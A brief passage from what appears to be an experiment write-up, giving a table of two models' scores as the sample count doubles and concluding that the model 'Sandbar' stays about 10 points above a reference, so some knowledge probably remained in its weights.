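| 200 | 34% | 31% |
| 400 | 39% | 33% |
| 800 | 44% | 36% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 37% |
| 3,200 | 48% | 38% |

The last doubling adds only one point to each model's score. Sandbar finishes 10 points above the reference, well beyond the sampling error of about 4 points, so some of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, and the claim covers only prompts.
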